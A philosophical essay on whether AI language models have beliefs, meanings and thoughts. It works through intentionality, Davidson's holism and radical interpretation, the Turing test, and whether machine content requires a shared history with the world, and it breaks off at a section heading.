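# Whether AI systems have beliefs, meanings and thoughts

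## What it means for a state to have content

Beliefs are about things, and so are sentences, maps and fuel gauges. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, and the *intentional content* of a state or sentence is what it is about and how it presents that thing as being. People plainly have states with content, since they believe, want and fear things, and what they believe is true or false. Whether a machine could have such states is an old question. In the seventeenth century, Descartes denied that a machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with that passage. Language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, now do roughly what Descartes ruled out. The dispute is now about whether anything in them, or in what they write, is about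 the world in the way a belief is.

A commuter saw the barrier at a bridge last night, so she believes the bridge is closed. A road crew has printed "The bridge is closed" on a sign, and a language model has produced the same sentence in reply to a question about traffic. What are the belief, the sign and the reply each about, and what makes each of them true?

The commuter's belief is about the bridge she drives over every morning, and it is true if that bridge is closed. The sign is about whichever bridge it stands in front of, so when it is stacked in the depot with twenty others, it isn't about any particular bridge, though its words are the same. The model's case is less settled. If a user typed in the name of a bridge in his town, the reply appears to be about that bridge and to be false if traffic is moving over it. If he asked for the next line of a short story, there is probably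 no bridge whose condition could make the sentence true or false. Someone may object that even the reply about the real bridge is about it only because a reader takes it that way. Much of the literature on machine belief is about this objection.

### Propositions, truth conditions and concepts

The word "intentional" misleads newcomers because here it means being about something, not being done on purpose. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) points out that an intention, such as the intention to finish an article by a deadline, is just one mental state of this kind, no more central to the topic than a belief. He also notes that a thing can have content even when there is nothing for it to be about. The name "Zeus" purports to name someone, though it refers to nobody. A model's output that names a nonexistent bridge is in the same position.

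The commuter believes a *proposition*, that this bridge is closed, and the words on the sign express the same proposition once the crew has put the sign up. A French driver who reads "Le pont est fermé" on the other bank can believe it too. A proposition's *truth condition* is how the world must be for it to be true, here that the bridge is closed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes propositions from sentences in this respect. The English words could have meant something else, such as that the ferry is late, if the language had developed differently, but the proposition could not have had a different truth condition. This raises the question of what gives a string of words, or a state of a brain or a computer, one truth condition rather than another. Having a truth condition is also different from being true. If the bridge has reopened and the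 crew forgot to take the sign down, the sign has the same truth condition it had yesterday but is now false.

Two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ in content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the standard example. The ancient Greeks had two names for the planet Venus, Hesperus and Phosphorus, and believed that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not. They were thinking of one object in two ways without knowing it. Likewise, the commuter can believe that her bridge is closed without believing that the oldest iron bridge in the county is closed, even if it is the same bridge.

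A physicist could describe the closed bridge as an arrangement of particles, but that description would not give the content of the commuter's belief, because she does not think of the bridge that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) makes the same point about a parked car. It also states a widely accepted minimum, the conceptual constraint, which is that a specification of what someone believes should use only concepts that she has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts describes them as elements of thought that a thinker can recombine. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a requirement, so that anyone who can think that the bridge is closed and that the shop is open must also be able to think that the bridge is open and that the shop is closed. A thinker can also apply a concept wrongly, as the commuter does if she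 takes a long jetty in the fog for a bridge. *Conceptual content* is content made up of concepts, and beliefs and desires are the usual examples of states that have it.

Some states seem to carry information about the world without requiring concepts. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, and they can do so without a representation of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought. The early stages of vision are similar. Some theorists leave concepts out of their account of content altogether. Robert Stalnaker treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things could be that would make it true, so the content doesn't depend on how the thinker grasps it. A philosopher who accepts this account can still say that believing something takes concepts, while perceiving it does not. The choice of standard matters for machines because a system might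 meet an undemanding standard for having content but fail a demanding one.

### The same content, believed and wanted

The commuter believes that the bridge is closed. Her neighbour, who lives beside the approach road and hates the traffic, desires that the bridge be closed. They have different *propositional attitudes* to the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as a belief, desire or intention, whose content we can state with a that-clause.

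Beliefs and desires differ in their aim, or direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. If the bridge turns out to be open, the commuter's belief is wrong and she ought to give it up. The neighbour's desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and he can go on wanting the closure or write to the council. Some philosophers make the aim of fitting the world part of the definition of belief, and deny that a state is a belief unless the norm of truth governs it.

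Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why this difference matters for understanding an AI system. If a system represents an earthquake, we need to know whether it represents the earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough either. If *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, the proposition could be an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers adds attitudes that come in degrees, such as a *credence* of 0.25 that it will rain, and suppositions, which a thinker entertains only to see what follows from them.

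### Original and derived content

The sign has its content because people gave it that content. If nobody had ever read or written English, the same marks would be about nothing. Philosophers call this *derived* content and contrast it with *original* content, which a thing has in its own right. They usually assume that the commuter's belief has original content, meaning that it would be about the bridge even if nobody interpreted her.

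The distinction between original and derived intentionality helps defend Franz Brentano's 1874 proposal that intentionality is the mark of the mental, so that everything mental is about something and nothing else is. Gas gauges and road maps look like counterexamples. Brentano's defenders answer that only *original* intentionality is special to minds, but they must then explain how other things derive theirs from it. Speaks describes the best-developed attempt, which comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. On his account, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. What an expression means in a community then depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language when thinking alone, and that plenty of ordinary talk goes on without such elaborate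 intentions. Speaks still finds widespread, though far from universal, agreement that the intentionality of language can be explained somehow in terms of the intentionality of minds.

Most recent philosophers think original content must be explained in terms that do not themselves mention content. As Jerry Fodor put it, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." On one theory, an internal state is about bridges because bridges cause it. Another adds a learning period, so that the state is about whatever it occurred with while the creature was learning. On Ruth Millikan's theory, content depends on the state's biological function, meaning what the state is there to respond to. Only this last theory is stated in biological terms, and its defenders can ask whether training might confer a function as evolution does.

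Derived content is still content. A road sign can be false and send a driver the wrong way. So anyone who says that a model's sentences have only derived content is saying that they represent the world as a sign does, not that they are meaningless.

### How a language model is built

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers first train the network to predict text. It receives text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Given "To be or not to", it should put most of the probability on "be". An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in these predictions, and repeats this over often trillions of words of text. To write, the model adds a likely token to the text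 and runs again on the longer text.

After its initial training, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers address this with *post-training*, in which they train the network further on example conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers. They now also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

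Many models also work with more than text. *Look, Recite, Then Answer* (2025) describes a model in which visual encoders turn images into a form that the language network can use. Developers also build models into *agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model meant for such work, including planning, calling other software, searching the web and running code.

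A model may output "The bridge is closed" on the basis of a photograph of the barrier, a traffic service it queried a second earlier, or nothing more than its training on old text. Some philosophers think these differences are decisive, and others think they hardly matter.

The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so should not be said to have beliefs. The argument also ignores post-training. Its failure, however, is not a reason to think that AI systems have beliefs.

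### Four questions

People who argue about whether language models "really understand" are often arguing about different things. At least four questions are in play:

1. Do the sentences that a model produces mean anything?
2. Do any of its internal states represent anything?
3. Does the system have beliefs and desires?
4. Does it think?

The road sign shows that a sentence can be meaningful without representing states behind it, since a sheet of metal has none. The same distinction between meaningful words and representing states comes up in arguments about models. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has applied Millikan's theory of language to them. On this theory, a form of words has a truth condition when it does its job by means of a mapping onto states of affairs, and Grindrod holds that a model's words do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks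 of treating models as human, replies that even if all this is correct, it gives no reason to attribute anything mental to the model. The reply is fair, but it doesn't count against Grindrod's claim that the model's words have truth conditions.

Chalmers thinks that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, though it may well have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. He proposes studying "generalized propositional attitudes" in AI systems, a category broad enough to include the thermostat's states, so that researchers can look for models of the world and goals without first deciding whether the system has a mind. This is a sensible approach to the research, but it does not settle whether AI systems have beliefs.

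The answer depends heavily on which account of belief one accepts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. For instance, if having a belief means being disposed to behave and reason in certain ways, a language agent can have beliefs. The paper allows an exception for accounts that tie belief to the particular inner workings that psychology finds in humans, since a neural network's workings are so unlike ours.

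Thinking, unlike believing, is an activity. The commuter still believes that the bridge is closed while she is asleep. She is thinking when she wakes up and works out that she will miss her meeting because the bridge is closed and the ferry does not start until eight. Chalmers suggests a parallel in networks, where the weights would hold standing beliefs, like hers about the bridge, and the momentary activity would hold judgements. Philosophers disagree about how much thinking requires. Paul Boghossian requires a reasoner to take her premises to justify her conclusion, and on an account like his a system without beliefs cannot reason. Buckner has defended a much lower threshold, meant to include animals without language, and a system might reach it whether or not it has beliefs.

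The main views answer different questions on this list. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings from behaviour alone. He held that a creature has thoughts only if it has a history of reacting, along with another creature, to things in a world they share. Sceptics who doubt that a model's sentences have meaning hold that training on text alone never connects words to things, while their opponents hold that the words refer because the people who wrote the training text used them to refer. Representationalists hold that some of a network's internal states are about the world, and they look for evidence by reading information off those states and by altering them to see how the output changes. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour.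 Others argue that mastery of a language is enough for thought, so a model that has it thinks. Some reject all talk of a model's beliefs as anthropomorphism, or accept it only as a useful fiction.

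## Three properties of beliefs and other propositional attitudes

Whether a machine can have beliefs depends on what a state must be like to count as a belief. Davidson gave the most developed answer, and he meant it for propositional attitudes in general. On his view:

1. A sentence that is true or false can express the content of an attitude.
2. Attitudes come only in networks, so nobody has just one.
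3. The content of a thought depends on the same kinds of facts as the meaning of a sentence.

Davidson argues for all three in "What Thought Requires". In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" he groups the features of the mental differently, as holism, externalism and normativity, and claims that none of them holds without the others. *Externalism* means that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. *Normativity* means that we can identify someone's attitudes only by treating that person as roughly rational. Both are part of his account of how thoughts get their content.

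### Contents that can be true or false

Unlike the commuter's belief that the bridge is closed, her neighbour's desire that it be closed is neither true nor false, but a true or false sentence can still express what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes believing that there is eggplant for dinner as holding that proposition true, and desiring that there be eggplant for dinner as wanting it to be true. In both cases the sentence "There is eggplant for dinner" gives the content, and that sentence is true or false. The same holds for intentions, since what someone intends either comes about or does not.

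Davidson holds that beliefs and desires share this kind of content because they explain actions together. Someone flips a switch because she wants the light to be on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. The explanation works because both attitudes involve the light being on. If her desire had a different kind of content, her belief about the switch would give her no reason to act on it. Thoughts also have logical relations, as when the belief that a bridge is closed contradicts the belief that it is open. Davidson says that only thoughts and utterances have such relations.

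Some mental states don't fit this pattern. A man can love his sister or have a headache, and no that-clause gives the content of either state. So the property distinguishes propositional attitudes from other mental states.

A thinker also does not need to have a sentence in mind to have a belief or other attitude. Davidson compares attitudes with lengths. A stick has a length whether or not anyone assigns it a number, and we use numbers to keep track of how it compares with other sticks. In the same way, we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's attitudes. We can report in English what a French driver believes, even if he knows no English.

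Davidson also makes the stronger demand that a believer must understand that her belief could be false. In "The Problem of Objectivity" he describes someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and is surprised to find none. To be surprised in this way, she must grasp the difference between what she thought and what is the case. An earthworm that eats poison has made a mistake from our point of view, but Davidson denies that it has mistaken the poison for food, because the poison simply caused it to eat. He says much the same of a fly, which uses tiny gyroscopes behind its wings to steer and evades the swatter without thinking.

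Even if beliefs must be capable of being false, a believer may not need the idea of falsehood. A toddler seems to believe that her ball is under the sofa well before she could think about beliefs. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, calls Davidson's premise that every believer has this idea contestable, and it is much less secure than the claim that belief contents are true or false. The premise is important to Davidson because he goes on to argue that the idea of error requires triangulation, in which two creatures react to each other and to a shared object.

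### No belief comes alone

Davidson discusses in "Rational Animals" a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that animals without language can have beliefs. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up into the branches. Malcolm holds that anyone watching would say, correctly, that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

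Davidson asks what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? For a person, the question would have an answer, as it does for the commuter and the oldest iron bridge in the county, but it is hard to see what would settle it for the dog. We could avoid the question by saying only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that we then don't have to describe how the dog thinks of the tree, but the dog must still think of it in some way.

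He then asks whether the dog can think of the oak as a tree. To do that, it would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. There is no fixed list, and a creature could lack any one of these. But if it had none of them, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree rather than just about a tall thing where cats disappear.

This argument supports the claim that a dog could not have a belief about trees without having other beliefs. It does not prove that dogs have no beliefs. A dog might have a smaller network of beliefs, made up of concepts that don't match ours. Our sentence about the oak would then be a rough guide to what it thinks.

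Davidson gives a human example in "What Thought Requires". He could learn to pick out planets in the night sky, as small lights that don't twinkle, without having a clear idea of what a planet is. He would sort the lights correctly, but his sorting would not connect with anything else he knew. Desires depend on other attitudes too. In "Representation and Interpretation", he points out that wanting to win at chess requires a general idea of winning, which requires some idea of rules and games. The desire must also be able to compete with other desires. Davidson also applied this reasoning to the computers of his day.

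The connections between beliefs have to be of the right kind. If a woman believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, she should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure that she believes this, and she then says something that sounds like "Tahiti is west of Honolulu", Davidson thinks we have probably misunderstood her. His reason is that a belief is identified largely by its logical relations to other beliefs, so changing those relations changes which belief it is. His argument doesn't depend on how rarely people contradict themselves.

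Davidson agrees that people are often irrational, but replies that irrationality is possible only against a largely coherent background. He also distinguishes believing a contradiction from believing each of two contradictory things separately. He suggests that people do the latter because the mind has loosely separated parts, so two beliefs can both influence what someone does without her ever putting them together. This account fits ordinary self-deception well, but it leaves open how much incoherence a set of states can contain before they stop being beliefs. Davidson treats that as a matter of degree.

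Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If the content of a belief depends on all of a person's other beliefs, then two people who differ about anything share no beliefs. Suppose the commuter thinks the bridge dates from 1890 and her husband thinks it dates from 1910. Then they can't both believe that the bridge is closed, because each connects "bridge" to a different set of beliefs. They also can't disagree about its age, since one would have to accept and the other reject the same proposition. This would also be a problem for psychology, which generalises over people who believe the same thing.

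Davidson replies that he never claimed so much. He thinks having a concept requires some connections with other concepts, but denies that this stops two people from sharing concepts in any sense that communication requires. The couple agree on nearly everything about bridges, which is enough for them to argue about the date. Fodor and Lepore ask which connections matter to content. If no principle separates those that matter from those that don't, they argue, then either all of them matter or none do.

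I don't think that follows, and neither do many defenders of holism. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but some people are bald. The weaker reply is that the couple's beliefs are only similar. Fodor and Lepore answer that we would measure similarity by counting shared beliefs, which assumes that people can share beliefs. So the objection defeats the extreme form of holism but not the moderate form, though the moderate form does make it somewhat vague whether two people believe exactly the same thing.

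Michael Dummett, another of Davidson's main critics, objected that holism makes languages impossible to learn, because a child would have to grasp the whole language at once, whereas children learn in stages. A holist can reply that a child's early words mean something less definite than ours and come to match ours as she learns more.

### How finite parts give endless sentences and thoughts

Davidson's account of how thoughts get their content starts from sentences. There is no longest English sentence, and people constantly understand sentences they have never encountered. Yet people have finite minds, and each new word takes them time to learn. Davidson concluded that the meaning of a sentence must depend on a finite stock of words and a finite set of rules for combining them. Philosophers call this *compositionality*.

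Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, explains why assigning each word an object as its meaning does not account for compositionality. Suppose we take the sentence "Theaetetus flies" and assign the man Theaetetus to the name and the property of flying to the verb. We then have a list of two items, but listing them does not amount to saying that anyone flies. Adding a third item, the relation between a thing and a property it has, would only make the list longer. We need a rule that states what happens when someone puts the name and the verb together.

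Davidson found rules of the right sort in the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. Ludwig applies them to a tiny fragment of French, with two names, two predicates, and expressions for "not" and "and":

1. "Marie" refers to Mary.
2. "Jean" refers to John.
3. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person named is sleeping.
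4. A name, then "aime", then a name is true if and only if the first person named loves the second.
5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
6. Two sentences joined by "et" are true if and only if both are true.

None of these rules mentions the sentence "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie". We can still work out when it is true:

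- By rule 6, the whole sentence is true if and only if "Marie dort" is true and "ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true.
- By rules 3 and 1, "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping.
- By rule 5, "ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true.
- By rules 4, 2 and 1, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John loves Mary.
- So "Marie dort et ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and John does not love Mary.

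The last line is a theorem of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", which philosophers call a *T-sentence*. The derivation also shows what each word contributes to the result.

The names and predicates alone give six sentences, two with "dort" and four with "aime". Using "not" or "and" once gives 42 more. Using them twice gives another 546, if we count different groupings of the same words separately. Rules 5 and 6 apply to any sentence, including one already built with them, so the number of sentences has no limit.

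Thoughts seem to have the same structure. Someone who can think about John and Mary, about sleeping and loving, and who grasps "not" and "and", can think everything that these sentences express without having acquired each thought separately. Under Evans's recombination requirement, which philosophers call the *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for any object *b* she can think about. Evans limited this to combinations that make sense, so it does not require anyone to be able to think that the number seven is asleep. It also does not require the ability to think infinitely many thoughts. A creature with only the two names and two predicates above, and no "not" or "and", would satisfy it with six thoughts.

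According to Davidson, even the whole fragment is too simple to give a creature thoughts about objects. In "What Thought Requires" he considers a language with only names, predicates and words like "not" and "and". It has infinitely many sentences, but someone could state the truth conditions of the simple ones individually, without breaking them into parts, and use those to give the truth conditions of the rest. For Ludwig's fragment this would take six entries, none of which would need to treat "Marie" as standing for anyone. Davidson argues that to have the concept of an object, a thinker needs something like pronouns and the words "every" and "some", as in "Someone is sleeping, and John loves her". To interpret that sentence, we have to consider the objects that "her" might pick out.

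Using truth to explain meaning faces a well-known problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates with a German sentence. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. But because grass is green, it is also correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, and that doesn't explain what the German means. Davidson answered that we have to judge the whole theory. If the theory treats "Schnee" as a word for grass, it will wrongly imply that "Das ist Schnee" is false when a German speaker says it while pointing at a snowdrift. He added that these "if and only if" statements, called T-sentences, should hold as laws, and so should still be correct if snow were some other colour.

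These answers don't exclude every bad theory. Ludwig describes an objection from the 1970s in which we change rule 3 so that a name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person named is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4. Since 2 + 2 is always 4, the new rule gives the right result in every possible situation, yet "Marie dort" is not about arithmetic. In the French example we know which rules to use because we already know French. Davidson needed to explain what makes one theory correct for a speaker when nobody can start from a translation.

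### Radical interpretation

Davidson therefore imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about what a speaker means or believes. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) the speaker is Kurt, who says "Es regnet". Kurt accepts the sentence because of both what he takes it to mean and what he believes about the weather. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but at the start she knows neither.

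She begins with evidence she can gather without knowing either. Davidson assumes that she can tell when Kurt holds a sentence true, even if she can't tell what it means. She notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. After observing the same pattern in other German speakers on other days, she records that German speakers hold the sentence true, by and large, when and only when it is raining nearby.

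To infer a meaning from this pattern, she needs to assume something about Kurt's beliefs. Following Davidson's *principle of charity*, she treats him as mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. If Kurt is usually right about the weather near him, the circumstances in which he accepts the sentence are a good guide to when it is true. She can now propose a T-sentence: "Es regnet", said by a speaker at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time. She has also identified a belief, since when Kurt sincerely accepts the sentence, he believes that it is raining.

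Next she looks for structure. Kurt holds true two sentences joined by "und" exactly when he holds each of them true separately. This happens whatever the sentences are about, so "und" probably means "and". She writes rules like the six for French and uses them to predict which new sentences Kurt will accept. Some predictions fail, and then she has to decide whether Kurt has made a mistake or she has misunderstood him.

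Davidson gives an example of how she might decide. Suppose a learner says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. The learner may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or may be correctly using "cow" for a concept that covers both. This one sentence doesn't settle which. But if the learner also has a sentence that seems to mean "That's an udder", we can see whether the learner accepts it in front of cows and rejects it in front of bulls. A speaker's other beliefs can also explain a mismatch. Someone who doesn't know that dogs bark may hear barking on a dark night without coming to believe that a dog is nearby.

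Davidson's argument for the principle of charity is that we can identify a disagreement only if we agree about a lot else. If the interpreter took Kurt to be wrong about rain, streets, umbrellas and water all at once, she would have no reason to think that his sentence was about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two parts of the principle. *Coherence* requires her to find Kurt's attitudes largely rational. *Correspondence* requires her to take his simplest beliefs to be about the things in the world that cause them. Particular attributions can be wrong, but on Davidson's view the principle itself can't be, because interpretation is impossible without it.

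So far the interpreter has found meanings and beliefs but no desires. In later work Davidson started instead from evidence about which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. He drew on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which relates an agent's preferences to how likely she thinks things are and how much she wants them. In this theory, the value of "It will rain or it won't" is an average of the values of the two possibilities, weighted by their probability. So a rational agent can't prefer both "It will rain" and "It won't rain" to "It will rain or it won't". From patterns like this, the interpreter can identify the speaker's word for "not" before she knows what any sentence is about. She can then use the same evidence to work out degrees of belief, strengths of desire and finally meanings. Davidson called this the "Unified Theory".

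Fodor and Noam Chomsky complained that neither children nor working linguists learn languages in this way. Davidson agreed and said he had never claimed they did. He wanted to know what features of thought and speech make interpretation possible.

A more serious difficulty is that several theories may fit all the evidence equally well. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose work on translation inspired Davidson's method, imagined a speaker who says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "attached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. Davidson accepted that more than one theory could be correct, and compared such theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures.

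Ludwig finds this hard to accept. As the interpreter understands them, a theory about rabbits and a theory about rabbit parts describe the speaker as talking about different things. The natural conclusion is that the behavioural evidence is not enough to settle what he means. If so, we lose the main reason for thinking that charity is part of what it is to have beliefs, namely that interpretation succeeds with charity and fails without it. I find Ludwig's point persuasive, because the two theories are unlike two temperature scales, which convert by a formula and describe the same weather.

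### Whether the method shows what beliefs are

Ellis raises an objection that applies even if radical interpretation works perfectly. Davidson draws conclusions about what beliefs are from his account of how someone must find out what another person believes. He concludes, for example, that beliefs are by nature largely rational. But if an interpreter's method requires her to assume that Kurt is rational, it doesn't follow that nobody could have beliefs without being rational.

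Ellis argues that radical interpretation doesn't refute the view that beliefs are inner objects on display in the mind, like exhibits in a museum, though he calls this view confused. An interpreter can't see the exhibits, so a philosopher who holds the view could still accept every step of the method. He could agree that the interpreter has to rely on behaviour, assume that the speaker is mostly right, and work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together.

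Davidson's conclusions would follow more easily if we added the premise that, for every possible thinker, some possible interpreter could discover the thinker's beliefs from everything he would do in every circumstance. Davidson clearly accepts something like this, since he writes in "Representation and Interpretation" that "what we could not interpret is not thought". Ellis finds no argument for the premise in Davidson's work that doesn't already rely on it. Even Davidson's claim that only creatures with language can think rests on the same assumption, Ellis argues. The fact that we often interpret each other doesn't establish the premise either. Similarly, some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair must feel good to sit in.

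Ellis also offers a possible counterexample: a man who wants above all to stop anyone from finding out what he thinks, and who would die to prevent it. His beliefs and desires cause what he does, but it is not obvious that any interpreter could recover them from his behaviour, or even discover that he is hiding something. If Davidson replied that such a man is too irrational to count as a thinker, he would have to assume that thinkers must be interpretable, which is the premise in question.

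Davidson's best reply is in his essay "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values". He argues that we could worry about whether interpretation reveals what beliefs are really like only if we had some other concept of belief to compare it with. He thinks that we have none, and that the procedure for making sense of people is therefore just the procedure for finding out what is true of them. This would be a good reply if nobody had an alternative, but many philosophers think they have one, on which a belief is an internal state that represents the world and helps to cause behaviour. They would need to show that their account works, but Davidson can't dismiss it just by describing how interpreters proceed.

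The objection damages some of Davidson's claims more than others. The argument that the dog can't have a belief about trees without having other beliefs depends on what it takes for a belief to be about trees, and a defender of inner representations can accept it. The argument from finite minds to recombinable parts doesn't involve an interpreter either. But the claim that every possible believer must be largely rational and largely right about its surroundings does depend on the extra premise. If we reject that premise, we can't conclude that a machine lacks beliefs merely because nobody could interpret it.

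## The view that content requires a shared history with the world

Davidson wrote about machines in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He saw no reason in principle why a computer could not think, but he held that it can have thoughts about dogs or bridges only if it has a history of dealing with such things. He also held that nobody can discover such a history just by exchanging messages with the computer. If he is right, a machine confined to text means nothing by its words.

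### What an interrogator can learn from conversation

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in five minutes. Davidson thought this was probably right but considered the contest a distraction, because a computer can win it with tricks. If a pebble took part, an interrogator might even attribute its silence to bad temper.

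Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, describes real contests that support his view. In 1979 five psychiatrists each interviewed a person and PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and only one of the five identified both correctly. At the first Loebner Prize competition, in 1991, the program PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human by making whimsical remarks that never formed a coherent conversation.

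Davidson therefore dropped the comparison with a person and asked only whether the interrogator could tell that the machine was thinking. Suppose the machine answers in faultless English, and its answers fit the questions and show considerable knowledge. This can't be an accident, so the answers must draw on somebody's knowledge of English and of the world. If a person were secretly typing them, they would express that person's thoughts. If nobody is typing, perhaps only the programmer ever knew which words go with which things, and gave the machine only rules for getting from some words to others. A reader would then be right to find meaning in the answers, although the machine meant nothing by them. So the conversation is good evidence that the machine has the *syntax* of English, the rules for combining words, but it doesn't show whether the machine has a *semantics*, the right connections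 between its words and things.

People who send text messages also show us only words, yet we don't doubt that they mean something by them. According to Davidson, this is because we know they are people and so can assume they learned their words in the usual way, among other people and things. When we can't assume this, we have to watch the speaker among the things she talks about. Turing's set-up prevents the interrogator from doing either. Davidson therefore objects that the interrogator sees too little of the speaker's behaviour, whereas some critics accused Turing of behaviourism because he relied only on outward behaviour.

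Davidson would let the interrogator see the machine, to check whether it applies "dog" to dogs and "bridge" to bridges. For that, the machine needs some kind of body, with senses that pick up many of the things the interrogator notices. It doesn't matter to Davidson what the machine is made of. He says that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still think his friend was a person, and would change his mind about what people can be made of.

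Correct responses in the present are still not enough for Davidson. A manufacturer could fit a machine with a camera and a program so that it outputs "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears, even if it has never learned anything from dogs. Davidson compares it with a man who has only met "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but belong to another kind. When this man first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He differs from other speakers only in his past, since he says the same things as they do in the same situations. An interrogator who doesn't know a machine's past therefore has to keep watching it until it has acquired a history.

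### Representing information without having it

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson considers a computer that stores airline timetables, from which we can learn that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. He denies that the computer knows this, because having one belief requires having many others, and the computer doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. The timetable is *represented* in the system, since people can store and retrieve it, but the system doesn't *have* the information.

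Language models have largely closed this gap, at least in their answers. A current model can answer many questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays. But Davidson also says the information isn't the computer's own because a program consists of instructions for turning some formal patterns into others, and a complete description of the program leaves out what the patterns are about. Adding more sentences doesn't address this second reason.

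Davidson explains this with a man who tries to fall asleep by counting sheep. A few goats slip into the line, and the man is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He can pick out every animal by its number, and could list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11. But he can't state any general truth about goats, such as that they have horns, because numbers are the only terms he has. Similarly, a programmer can pick out every state of a computer in formal terms without being able to say which are true. Davidson adds that Tarski proved something related. We can describe a language's syntax within that language, but we can't define truth for it there without contradiction.

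Davidson says that a device running a program may have a semantics even though the program doesn't specify one. His argument shows only that someone who knows the program, and nothing else, can't tell what the device thinks or whether it thinks. Chalmers accepts this. He proposes to work out an AI system's attitudes from its computations and the relevant facts about its environment, whereas Davidson's radical interpreter started from behaviour.

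### Discriminating and having a concept

Suppose the council installs a camera at the commuter's bridge that sends an alert whenever the barrier is down. One morning a red and white lorry stops across the road, and the camera sends an alert. The engineers call this an error because they installed the camera to detect the barrier. But the camera has only responded to the lorry as it responds to barriers. It can respond differently to different scenes, but it cannot treat its own response as a mistake.

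For Davidson, this is the difference between telling barriers apart from other things and having the concept of a barrier, which requires an understanding of error that he denied to the earthworm. The commuter has that understanding, because if she mistakes the lorry for the barrier and then sees it drive away, she can tell for herself that she was wrong.

A language model often outputs an apology when a user complains, but this is weak evidence that it has the idea of error, because apologies usually follow complaints and a model may produce one even when its first answer was right. The evidence would be stronger if the model withdrew answers that failed a check and kept the others, however much the user complained. Davidson would still want to know how the model's words came to be about the things it had checked.

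### How two creatures fix what a thought is about

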